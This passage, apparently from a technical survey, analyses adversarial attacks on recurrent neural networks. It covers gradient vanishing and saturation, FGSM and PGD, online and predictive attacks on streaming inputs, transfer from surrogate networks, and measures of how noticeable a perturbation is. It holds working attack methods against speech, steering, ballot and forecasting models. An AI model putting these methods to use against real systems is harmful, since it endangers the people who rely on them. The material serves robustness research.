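In $L_2$, by contrast, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to the gradient, with a length of 0.44 in this example. It concentrates on the last steps, so barely changing the early steps is the right choice.

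### A network that remembers

Gradients can also vanish when the network has not forgotten anything. Return to the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.2,

$$h_t = \tanh(1.2\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

and let the sign of $h_{50}$ decide the label. Without input, this unit has two stable states, at about 0.66 and −0.66, and it moves towards whichever has the same sign as its current state. It can therefore store one binary choice indefinitely.

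If the state starts at 0.66 and all inputs are zero, each step multiplies the derivative by $1.2 \times (1 - 0.66^2)$, or about 0.68, so the derivative of the final state with respect to the first input is about 170 million times smaller than with respect to the last. However, changing the first input by −0.8 pushes the state just below zero, and it then drifts to −0.66 and stays there. The smallest change to a single input that flips the label is about 0.79 at both the first and last steps. If all 50 inputs change, about 0.06 each is enough.

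Pascanu and colleagues describe this behaviour in terms of attractors, the states a network converges to, and their basins, the regions from which it converges to them. When the gradient has vanished, a small change to an early state dies out because the network returns to the same attractor, but a larger change can push it into another basin. The distance to the edge of the basin determines the robustness radius, and the gradient does not indicate that distance.

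FGSM would still work on this unit, since all 50 derivatives have the correct sign and single precision can represent even the smallest. An attack that scales its perturbation with the size of the gradient would put almost all of it into the last few steps, although the first step is just as vulnerable.

### Saturation

The gradient in the previous example was small but usable. A saturated unit, one operating where its activation function is nearly flat, can make the gradient exactly zero. Suppose a network ends in the readout $\tanh(10z)$, where $z$ is a number computed from the hidden state, and the sign of the readout decides the label. At $z = 2$, the readout is $\tanh(20)$, which differs from 1 by less than $10^{-17}$. Single precision rounds it to 1, so the usual formula for the slope of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2$, gives zero.

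The derivative of $\tanh$ at 20 is about $1.7 \times 10^{-17}$, well within the range of single precision. But computing it as $1 - \tanh^2(20)$ gives zero, because $\tanh(20)$ rounds to 1 in both single and double precision. A formula that avoids the subtraction would preserve the derivative.

As with Goodfellow's staircase, FGSM then returns the input unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts from the original input. But the decision flips once $z$ falls by a little more than 2. The gradient is zero both when one input enters $z$ with a weight of 1, where the radius for changes to that input is 2, and when a thousand inputs do, where the $L_\infty$ radius is 0.002.

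Forgetting and saturation therefore have different implications for robustness. In the linear network, the early gradients are small because early inputs hardly affect the output, and no attack can do better. In the saturated readout, the gradient reflects a rounding error and gives no information about the radius. A plot of near-zero gradients, like Gong and Poellabauer's, is consistent with both cases.

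### The WaveCNN workaround

Instead of using WaveRNN's gradients, Gong and Poellabauer crafted their perturbations on WaveCNN, a feedforward substitute whose gradients covered the whole recording. WaveCNN processes each 40-millisecond frame with front-end layers of the same design as WaveRNN's, then joins the results from all the frames and passes them through six more convolutional layers instead of an LSTM.

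They trained both networks on IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 acted utterances by ten speakers, for three tasks: telling male from female speakers, telling sad from angry speech, and identifying which of four people was speaking. They scaled the audio to values between 0 and 1, applied FGSM twice to WaveCNN, and tested the resulting recordings on both networks.

| Task | Budget $\epsilon$ | WaveCNN error | WaveRNN error | Error from guessing |
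|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

The perturbed recordings still sounded natural. Ten listeners heard five recordings perturbed with a budget of 0.02, and they identified the emotion correctly every time and the gender 98% of the time.

These results give upper bounds on WaveRNN's robustness radius. Its error on the emotion task rose by 32 percentage points, so at least 32% of the test recordings went from correctly to incorrectly classified. The radius for each of those recordings is at most 0.015 in $L_\infty$. By the same reasoning, it is at most 0.02 for at least 19% of the recordings in the gender task, and at most 0.032 for at least 31% in the speaker task.

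It is less clear that the perturbations worked because they were adversarial. Gong and Poellabauer call 50% and 75% the upper limits on the error rate, but these are the rates for random guessing. An attack that turned every correct decision into a wrong one would push the error towards 100%. A network would also have an error near 50% on a balanced two-way task if noise made it give every recording the same label. The listeners heard recordings with an equivalent amount of white noise, but Gong and Poellabauer report no results for the two classifiers on such recordings.

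WaveRNN's errors also followed an odd pattern, staying constant at small budgets and then rising quickly past a certain level, while WaveCNN's rose steadily. At the budgets in the table, the attack did more damage to WaveRNN than to the network whose gradients it used. WaveRNN may just have been more sensitive to noise of that size. A white-noise test could have checked this.

If a direct attack with budget $\epsilon$ had failed on a recording and a transferred perturbation of the same size had succeeded, then $r(x) \le \epsilon$ would hold and the direct search would have missed a successful perturbation. Forgetting of the kind in the linear example could not explain this, because no perturbation of the same size does better than FGSM there. The cause would have to be a zero gradient, a misleading sign or some other weakness in the search.

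*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a case of vanishing gradients in a feedforward image classifier. FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy to 14.04% using its own gradients and to 13.22% using those of a separately trained surrogate. The averages hardly differ, but on some images only the surrogate's perturbation worked. For one such image, the classifier's loss was zero and its gradient gave no useful direction, while following the surrogate's gradient easily raised the loss.

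Gong and Poellabauer tested WaveRNN only with a transferred attack, so the comparison still needs a direct FGSM attack on it. They could also have added the perturbation made for WaveCNN to only the first 60,000 samples. If this had changed WaveRNN's decisions, it would have shown that the early audio mattered despite its tiny gradients. No change would have suggested that WaveRNN forgets the early audio, though a different perturbation of the same samples might still have worked.

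### Direct attacks on later speech models

Later work gives some evidence that direct attacks can succeed. *STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran PGD on Emo18, a network with three convolutional layers and a two-layer LSTM that recognises emotion from raw audio. The clips from the Italian dataset DEMoS were six seconds long at 16,000 samples per second, the same length as Gong and Poellabauer's recordings. With 20 iterations and a change of up to 0.05 per sample, PGD succeeded on 67.78% of the test clips, altering only about a tenth of the samples in each clip. On IEMOCAP, with a limit of 0.01 and clips of 8.7 seconds, it succeeded on 80.28%.

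This result contradicts the claim that vanishing gradients make gradient attacks fail on long audio, at least for this LSTM. The clips may have been vulnerable mainly in their last few seconds, but an attacker needs only one vulnerable part.

Chang and colleagues also used Emo18's gradients to train a second network to generate perturbations. On the DEMoS test clips, it succeeded 78.50% of the time with the same limit of 0.05 and fewer altered samples. PGD therefore failed on at least a tenth of the clips even though a perturbation within the limit existed. (An attack on one sample at a time scored 0.00%, so these rates do not seem to count clips that Emo18 already got wrong.) On the IEMOCAP test clips, however, PGD's success rate was nine points higher than the generator's.

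The same PGD attack succeeded on 99.05% of the DEMoS test clips when Chang and colleagues used it against wav2vec 2.0, a feedforward speech model. But it altered 23% of the samples in that run, compared with 10% for the recurrent network, Emo18, so the difference in success rates doesn't show how much harder Emo18 was to fool.

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, tested five gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, on networks that combine convolutional layers with an LSTM. All five reduced accuracy significantly for German, Italian and English speech. But the LSTM was bidirectional, so it also read each clip backwards, which put the start of the clip near the end of that pass. The input was also a spectrogram with 261 time frames, which the convolutional layers shortened further. Gradients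 in these networks therefore avoided much of the long path that worried Gong and Poellabauer.

### The 2017 dispute over saturated networks

Researchers had already argued over whether saturation makes a network robust or merely hides its weaknesses. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took the idea of saturation from neurons, parts of which behave like switches. They trained feedforward networks with a penalty that pushed the units onto the flat parts of their activation functions. They tested the networks on classifying handwritten digits, using FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.25.

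| Network | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Saturated: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid units | 97.6% / 0% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| Fully connected, ReLU units | 98.1% / 0.41% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

A sigmoid maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and a ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero. The saturated networks lost little accuracy under attack, and Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger methods. They used gradient descent to try to make the network label an altered image of one digit as another chosen digit. This usually worked on the ordinary network in fewer than ten iterations, but for some pairs of digits, such as 3 and 7, it failed on the saturated network even after 30 million. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases within 1,000 iterations.

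Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this to the shape of the function that the networks had learned. The saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped along a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. On a flat stretch, the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to move. But the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network depends on the distance to the nearest jump in any direction, and a line between two images tests only one direction.

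Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* by training similar networks and examining their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM did not change the image. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

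Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, which is the number that multiplies a unit's input before the sigmoid. In the readout example above, this would mean replacing $\tanh(10z)$ with $\tanh(z)$. The slope at $z = 2$ is then 0.07 instead of zero, and its sign correctly shows that the attacker should lower $z$. They used the copy only to craft the perturbation, which they then tried on the original network.

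The saturated sigmoid network's accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the saturation was in the softmax, the final function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Scaling down the raw scores reduced that network's accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, and said they could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They also did not repeat the long iterative attacks. In the 30-million-step runs, the image kept changing, so those gradients cannot all have been zero. Nayebi and Ganguli also gave an argument that does not depend on gradients. The saturated networks had a few very large weights and many near zero, and in a simple linear classifier, weights distributed like this increase the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The true radius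 of the saturated networks may therefore have been somewhat larger than usual, but in Brendel and Bethge's versions it was still small enough for FGSM to succeed on nearly every image.

Both papers studied feedforward networks, and the repair might be less reliable on a recurrent one. Reducing the gain at every step changes how long the network remembers. The tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.2 can store a sign indefinitely, but at half the gain its only stable state is zero, and it forgets its starting point within a few steps. The modified network's gradients would then understate the importance of early inputs. Reducing the gain only in the final readout avoids this problem, but it helps only if the gradient vanishes there.

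### Saturation without a defence

Networks can saturate without any special training. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In one experiment on ResNet-20, a convolutional network, all 1,000 images tested had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD because the output probabilities had rounded to 1 and 0.

The usual loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the raw scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For one image of a mark, ResNet-20's raw scores were about 49 and −49, so the probabilities rounded to exactly the correct ones and the gradient was zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) also finds that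 attacks with this loss overestimate robustness partly because of underflow and rounding, and proposes rescaling the scores to reduce the error.

The ballot experiments replaced the cross-entropy with the difference between the two raw scores, which doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. For ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, an improved version of PGD that used the cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% for every budget up to 255/255. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so the attack must have been broken. With the new loss, accuracy fell to 92.1% at a budget of 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255.

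Fixing the gradient does not always reveal a fragile network. At 8/255 the repaired attack still failed on every image. But when the training set also included ambiguous marks, the same attack fooled ResNet-20 on every image at 4/255, where the cross-entropy version had left it 16.8% accurate.

A recurrent classifier usually ends in a softmax too, so its gradient can vanish there before it reaches the recurrent layers. Attacks that use raw scores, such as Carlini-Wagner, avoid this problem but can still fail if tanh units or gates further back have saturated.

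### Exploding gradients

If the factors in the product stay above 1, the gradient grows. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes the effect of a past state on the current loss as becoming either negligible or dominant as the time between them grows. For training, Pascanu and colleagues proposed rescaling any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. FGSM doesn't need this because it discards the size of the gradient.

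A very large gradient can indicate real fragility. When the state of the tanh unit with a weight of 1.2 is zero, it lies on the boundary between two basins, and the direction of a 0.001 change determines whether it ends up near 0.66 or −0.66. The derivative of about 9,100 predicts a change of 9 in the final state, which is impossible for a tanh unit, but it predicts the direction correctly.

In a larger network, the sign of the gradient may be correct only over a very short distance, because many decision boundaries can lie close together and the gradient can reverse direction a short distance from the original input. A single FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ could cross several boundaries and reach an input that gets the original label again. PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it has a better chance of ending at an input the network misclassifies.

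## Attacks that must work while the sequence is still arriving, and stay unnoticed

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all start from a complete input, but many recurrent networks act on inputs as they arrive. By the time an attacker has computed a change to a camera frame, the network may already have steered in response to it, and the next frame has not arrived. A feedforward attack can therefore fail on a recurrent network even with perfect gradients, because it needs inputs that the attacker can no longer change or cannot yet see.

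Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, measured this effect on live speech. Their target was DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with recurrent layers, whose word error rate was 11.3% without an attack. PGD raised the rate to 100.9% when computed from the whole recording (the rate can pass 100% because extra words count as errors). For an online version, they computed the perturbation from audio that had already arrived and added it to the audio that came next. At the same amplitude, this raised the error rate to only 20.5%, although the network was no more robust than before.

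They did much better by training a second network to predict the perturbation. This network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of noise to play half a second later. The noise raised the error rate to 80.2%. When they played the noise made for one recording over another, the rate was 35.0%. Much of the effect therefore came from fitting the noise to the speech.

### A target for every step

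Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, set out a general version of the problem for recurrent networks that give an output at every step. Their attacker knows the network's weights and has examples of typical input streams, but cannot alter past inputs or see future ones. The attacker chooses a target output $y_i^a$ for each step, which may change over time, and tries to minimise

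$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}(\hat y_i,\, y_i^a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's output at step $i$, computed from the perturbed input $x_i + \delta_i$ and the hidden state that the earlier perturbed inputs have produced. At step $t$, only $\delta_t$ is still open to choice. It changes the output at step $t$ directly and can change every later output through the hidden state.

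Giving the steps different weights produces different attacks. If only the last step has weight, the attacker tries to change a single final label. A "time-window" attack rewards errors during a chosen interval and correct outputs outside it, which could help the attacker avoid detection. A "surprise" attack maximises the gap between the largest error and the average error, because a sudden jerk of the steering wheel is more dangerous than a slow drift. In the driving experiment, the surprise attack made this gap about twice as large as the ordinary attacks did.

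### Greedy, clairvoyant and predictive attacks

Joe and colleagues compare three main ways to choose $\delta_t$. The Greedy attack minimises the loss at the current step and ignores the effect on later steps. The Clairvoyant attack runs PGD on the whole remaining sequence, using the true future inputs. It is impossible in practice and serves as a benchmark.

The Predictive attack replaces the true future with forecasts of the next $K$ inputs, sampled from a separate recurrent network trained on examples of the stream. It runs PGD on the current perturbation $\delta_t$ and the $K$ future ones together, using the average loss over several sampled forecasts. It then applies only $\delta_t$ and repeats the procedure when the next real input arrives.

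The linear network $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$ from the previous section shows the problem with being greedy. If only the final label matters, the loss is zero at each of the first 49 steps, so a Greedy attacker does nothing until step 50. It then needs a change about ten times as large as the change an attacker would need at each step if it perturbed all 50.

Joe and colleagues tested the attacks on six datasets, using networks with an LSTM layer and inputs scaled from 0 to 1. For classification, they measured the share of time steps at which the network gave the attacker's target label. For the two regression tasks, steering and electricity use, they measured the mean squared error between the output and the target value, so a lower error means a better attack. The table gives results at one budget per dataset, including a test in which they mixed random noise into the forecasts.

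| Dataset | Output at each step | Steps | Budget | Greedy | Predictive | Predictive, noisy forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit 3 or 8 | 28 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| FashionMNIST | One of ten kinds of clothing | 28 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mortality | Whether a hospital patient will die | 48 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| User | Which of 22 people is moving | 50 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
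| Udacity | Steering angle (error) | 20 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Energy | Electricity use (error) | 50 | – | – | – | – |

On average, the Predictive attack reached 98% of the Clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138% of the Greedy attack's. These averages cover only the classification tasks, at the largest budget tried on each. The Predictive and Clairvoyant attacks are probably closest at that budget, since neither can succeed on more than 100% of the steps. The Clairvoyant attack is also a PGD search that may miss better perturbations, although Joe and colleagues call it an upper bound on what any attack can achieve.

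The Predictive attack doesn't need a good forecast to work fairly well. When Joe and colleagues replaced the forecast with inputs drawn at random from past data, the attack still achieved 93% of its original performance. Accounting for the hidden state therefore seems to matter more than predicting the next inputs accurately, at least on these tasks.

On the User dataset, however, noisy forecasts made the Predictive attack worse than the Greedy one. Looking too far ahead also hurt, because the forecasts became unreliable and the attack optimised against inputs that never arrived. On the driving task, the attack needed 0.25 seconds per step to reach 90% of its full performance, but camera frames arrive about every 0.03 seconds, so it would have to run about eight times faster. The attack was fast enough for the hospital records, which arrive once an hour.

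### Steering the hidden state

A forecast and a PGD search at every step take a lot of computation. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid both by using control theory, which studies how to steer a system with inputs over time. They run two copies of the network, one on the original inputs and one on the perturbed ones, and choose each perturbation to push the two hidden states further apart.

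Let $e_t$ be the difference between the hidden states and $B_t$ the derivative of the perturbed copy's next state with respect to its current input. The simplest version of the attack is

$$\delta_t = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(B_t^{\top} e_t\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size. The difference $e_t$ can be replaced by the gradient of some other quantity that the attacker wants to raise, such as the network's confidence in a wrong label. This is useful at the start, when the two states are identical and $e_t$ is zero.

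Each perturbation takes the same time to compute however long the sequence is, because it depends only on the current input and hidden states. The total time still grows with the length of the sequence, as it does for an unrolled network, but the attacker doesn't need to store past inputs or know future ones. Because the attack doesn't account for later steps, it may push the hidden state in a direction that is best now but poor later.

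### When a diverging perturbation exists

Deka and colleagues prove that a perturbation can make the hidden states keep moving apart if the network satisfies a certain condition. For a plain tanh network, and in the notation used earlier, they give it as

$$W_{ii} > \frac{1}{1-\tanh^2(z_i)} + \sum_{j \ne i} |W_{ij}|$$

for every unit $i$ and every possible hidden state, where $z_i$ is the total input to that unit before the tanh. Each unit has to reinforce its own state more strongly than the other units can disturb it, even when it is close to saturation. Any difference between the two copies then grows by itself, and the perturbation makes it grow faster.

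No tanh network can satisfy this condition at every state. As the state of unit $i$ runs from −1 to 1, $z_i$ covers an interval of width $2W_{ii}$, so its magnitude is at least $W_{ii}$ somewhere in that interval. At that point, the first term on the right is larger than $W_{ii}$. The result must also fail because hidden states confined between −1 and 1 cannot keep separating exponentially.

The condition can hold in part of the state space. For the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.2 and no input, it holds while the state is within about 0.36 of zero, near the boundary between the two basins, but not near the stable states.

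The condition also covers only hidden states, and two states can move apart and still produce the same label. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a network that violates it may be just as easy to fool, so a violation is not evidence of robustness.

### A bound on the separation

Deka and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far their perturbation can separate the states. The bound grows linearly with the size of the perturbation and the network's sensitivity to its inputs, but exponentially with the network's sensitivity to its own previous state. They conclude that the recurrent weights matter more for robustness than the input weights.

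One step in their derivation can fail. It treats a weighted sum of the differences between hidden units as if it were at least as large as a fixed fraction of their overall size, but positive and negative differences can cancel to make the sum zero. A more direct argument leads to the same conclusion. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ per step gives $\|e_t\| \le \|W\|\|e_{t-1}\| + \|U\|\epsilon$, and therefore

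$$\|e_t\| \le \epsilon\,\|U\|\,\big(1 + \|W\| + \dots + \|W\|^{t-1}\big)$$

If the final state must move some distance to change the label, this gives a lower bound on the budget of any attack. For the linear network above, where the slope is exactly 1, the bound is 0.1005, which is the true radius. For the tanh unit with a weight of 1.2, the bound is about 0.000015 over 50 steps, but the attacker needs about 0.06. The bound is valid in both cases, but it is about 4,000 times too small in the second.

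### How well the control-theoretic attack worked

Deka and colleagues tried the attack on four tasks. Their smallest network, a GRU with two hidden units, classified sine waves by their period. For one signal, they also computed a perturbation with an optimal control method that used the whole sequence. This perturbation and the one from the attack both made the network misclassify the signal, and they changed sign at about the same times.

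The clearest results come from a plain RNN that reads MNIST digits one row at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and to 29.76% with changes of up to 0.1. At 0.3 it was 10.29%, about the rate for random guessing. The robustness radius in $L_\infty$ was therefore at most 0.05 for at least a third of the test images, a bound obtained without using rows that had not yet arrived.

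On recordings from motion sensors, the attack's success depended strongly on the activity. Among recordings that the network had classified correctly, the attack changed the label of all those of sitting or standing, 85% to 89% of those of walking, including on stairs, and only 21% of those of lying down. Recordings of lying down may be far from those of the other activities, perhaps because gravity acts along a different axis of the sensor, or the attack may have chosen poor directions.

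For film reviews, the attack passed through the text once and replaced words as it reached them, choosing from substitutes that fit the preceding words according to the language model GPT-2. Deka and colleagues show two reviews whose labels it reversed, but give no success rate.

### Recent attacks on streaming forecasts

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil consider an attacker who cannot see the target model's weights. The model predicts how much capacity a mobile operator should reserve. The attacker controls some of the devices on the mobile network, and so can raise or lower current traffic but cannot change traffic already recorded.

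At each step, the attacker forecasts the next traffic value and queries the target with three versions of the current value: unchanged, raised by $\epsilon$, and lowered by $\epsilon$. They then apply the version with the largest expected cost. With an accurate forecast and changes equal to 10% of peak traffic, the cost on the targeted predictions rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Less accurate forecasts weakened the attack.

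*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) also attacks forecasts made from streaming data, in this case household electricity use, but perturbs fewer than 10% of the time steps. It reports errors up to 2.42 times the baseline. The attack is meant to strike when the forecaster is confident, but unusually wide prediction intervals trigger it, and these normally indicate uncertainty. *INTARG* measures the error only at the attacked steps, so some of the increase may come from choosing moments that were hard to predict anyway.

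Both of these targets are convolutional networks that read a fixed window of recent values. In the mobile network experiments, the window held six values, so a perturbed value could affect six forecasts before it left the window. A recurrent network has no such cut-off, and a change may persist in its hidden state for much longer. The two studies confirm that online attacks work on streaming data, but they don't retest what Joe and colleagues found about hidden states. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) considers a model closer to a recurrent network, since a state-space model also carries a state from step to step. The attacker adds a signal to the model's incoming data.

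### When a small change is easy to see

An attacker may also need to avoid being noticed, and a perturbation budget is a poor guide to whether people will notice a change. Wang and colleagues made a 37.72% change to a single value in a photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The two changes are equal in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. But a typical photograph for an image classifier has about 50,000 pixels, while the recording has only 96 values, and people see the change to it as a spike in a smooth line. Wang and colleagues present this as a toy case, and one pair of pictures can't show how large a change people would notice in general.

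*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists attacks that preserve the smoothness of a series and the dependence between its steps as an open problem. An attack built for feedforward networks may therefore find a perturbation that is within its budget but useless in practice because anyone could see it.

Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, the Camouflage Coefficient. Suppose that a series from class $i$ becomes an adversarial series $x^*$, which the network assigns to class $j$. Then

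$$C(x^*) = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}$$

where $m_i$ is the average of all the test series in class $i$, and $d_i$ is the average distance of those series from $m_i$. The coefficient compares how far $x^*$ is from the centre of its original class with how far it is from the centre of the class the network chose, after allowing for how spread out each class is. Below 1, the series is relatively closer to its original class. Above 1, Wang and colleagues consider the attack a partial failure, since the network's answer is no longer surprising.

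### What the Camouflage Coefficient misses

The formula does not include the original series $x$, so the coefficient cannot measure how much the attacker changed the series. A single spike, like the one in the heartbeat recording, might barely change the distance to either centre.

The two measures can diverge widely, as Wang and colleagues' own results show. On the series that their method TSFool selected as targets, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner had almost the same average coefficient (0.898 and 0.897), but FGSM's average perturbation was 77% of the data's range, compared with 6% for Carlini-Wagner.

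The coefficient also depends on which series an attack starts from. All nine of the other attacks had lower coefficients on TSFool's targets than on the full test sets, and Boundary Attack's fell from 0.88 to 0.62, below TSFool's 0.81. TSFool's advantage on this measure therefore comes at least partly from choosing suitable targets. TSFool's coefficient was above 1 on two of the bone-outline datasets.

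To check the coefficient against human judgment, Wang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers adversarial heartbeat recordings from one dataset, ECG200. For each of seven recordings made by TSFool, the volunteers judged whether it fitted its original class or the class assigned by the network better. Most chose the original class in five cases. The volunteers then compared seven pairs, each containing a TSFool and a PGD version of the same recording, and in each pair most preferred TSFool's version.

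TSFool had the lower coefficient on this dataset, 0.63 against 0.97, but its perturbations were also about half the size of PGD's, so the second test can't separate the effect of the coefficient from the effect of perturbation size. The volunteers also judged only which class a recording resembled and weren't asked whether it looked tampered with.

Dynamic time warping is another alternative to the usual norms. It stretches or compresses two series in time to line them up before comparing them, so a heartbeat that arrives one step late counts as a small change. Unlike the coefficient, it compares the adversarial series with the original.

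The most direct test of an online attack is to ask people to do the task themselves. Chiquier and colleagues had people transcribe speech with and without the attack's noise. The noise increased their errors by only 4%, so they could still understand the speech. But they could probably hear the noise, which Chiquier and colleagues compare to a quiet air conditioner.

### Online robustness and the robustness radius

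Suppose that an online attacker follows a rule $\pi$ that chooses each $\delta_t$ using only the inputs up to step $t$. Let $\rho_\pi(x)$ be the smallest budget per step at which this rule changes the network's decision on the sequence $x$. An attacker who has the whole sequence could use the same perturbation, so

$$\rho_\pi(x) \ge r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the robustness radius with the same per-step budget. A network is therefore never less robust to an online attacker than to one who has the whole sequence. The same reasoning applies to any requirement that the change be hard to notice, because it only removes perturbations that the attacker could otherwise have used.

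The attacker has to fix the rule before knowing which sequence will arrive. Otherwise, they could write a rule that plays back the best perturbation for that sequence, and the two quantities would be equal.

They can also be equal when later inputs don't affect the best choice. In the linear network above, lowering every input is best whatever comes next, so the online attacker needs the same 0.1005 as any other attacker.

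An online attacker can need a much larger budget than one who knows the whole sequence when the right choice depends on a later input. Take a toy network that stores its first input, multiplies it by its second, and changes its label if the product is below −0.2. The first input is 0, and the second will be either 1 or −1. An attacker who knows the second input in advance needs a budget of about 0.17 per step. An online attacker has to raise or lower the first input before seeing the second, and a wrong guess increases the budget needed to about 1.17 per step. No fixed rule can guarantee success on both sequences with a smaller budget.

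An online attack may therefore fail only because the attacker lacks the future inputs, as with PGD on DeepSpeech. A steering network could be hard to attack on the road and still give the wrong angle after a tiny change to recorded footage of the same drive.

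## Carrying perturbations from one network to another

Perturbations crafted on a surrogate network have had mixed results on recurrent targets. Those that Gong and Poellabauer crafted on WaveCNN raised WaveRNN's error rate, while those Wang and colleagues transferred to LSTMs had almost no effect. Experiments on speech, video, malware and sensor data have given success rates from 0% to 100%.

### A first-order formula for transfer

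Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple estimate of how much a transferred perturbation does. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an input $x$, and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. Over a short enough distance both losses are nearly linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ raises the surrogate's loss by about $\hat g \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$ in $L_2$, the one that raises it most points along the gradient:

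$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|}$$

The attacker now adds this $\delta$ to the target's input, and the target's loss rises by about $g \cdot \delta$. A dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack of the same length would raise the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|$. The cosine is therefore the share of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, the perturbation lowers the target's loss.

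The formula doesn't depend on the length of the surrogate's gradient, so a surrogate with tiny gradients works if their direction is right. Even a small cosine can be useful. Two random directions in a recording of 16,000 samples typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.008, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is still much better than adding noise.

For perturbations limited in $L_\infty$, the attacker uses $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, and the loss rises by about

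$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2p-1)$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient, and $p$ is the share of that sum on coordinates where the two gradients have the same sign.

The choice of norm can decide whether a transfer looks good or bad. The linear network $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$ from earlier runs for 50 steps and gives the early inputs less weight. A feedforward surrogate that weights all 50 steps equally agrees with it in sign at every step, so in $L_\infty$ the transferred perturbation is as good as a direct one, and both flip the label at 0.1005. In $L_2$ the cosine between the two perturbations is only 0.61, because the surrogate puts too much of the perturbation on early steps, which have little effect on the target. The transferred perturbation needs a length of 0.71 to flip the label, compared with 0.44 for the direct one.

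### Insensitive targets and misaligned surrogates

Two factors in the formula depend on the networks, so a transfer can do badly in two ways. In the example below, the losses are linear and the label changes once the target's loss rises by 0.9.

| | Insensitive target | Misaligned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the target's gradient | 2 | 18 |
| Cosine between the gradients | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss rise, transferred perturbation of length 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
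| Loss rise, direct perturbation of length 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Length needed to change the label, transferred | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length needed to change the label, direct | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The transferred perturbation has the same effect on both targets, although one of them is nine times easier to fool. Anyone with access to both networks can distinguish the two cases by running one backward pass on each and computing the gradient norm and the cosine between the gradients. Experiments on recurrent networks usually report only the success rate.

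The norm of the gradient indicates robustness only when compared with the rise needed to change the label, which the example sets at 0.9 for both networks. Multiplying a linear classifier's raw score by ten makes the score's gradient ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms. In their tests, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

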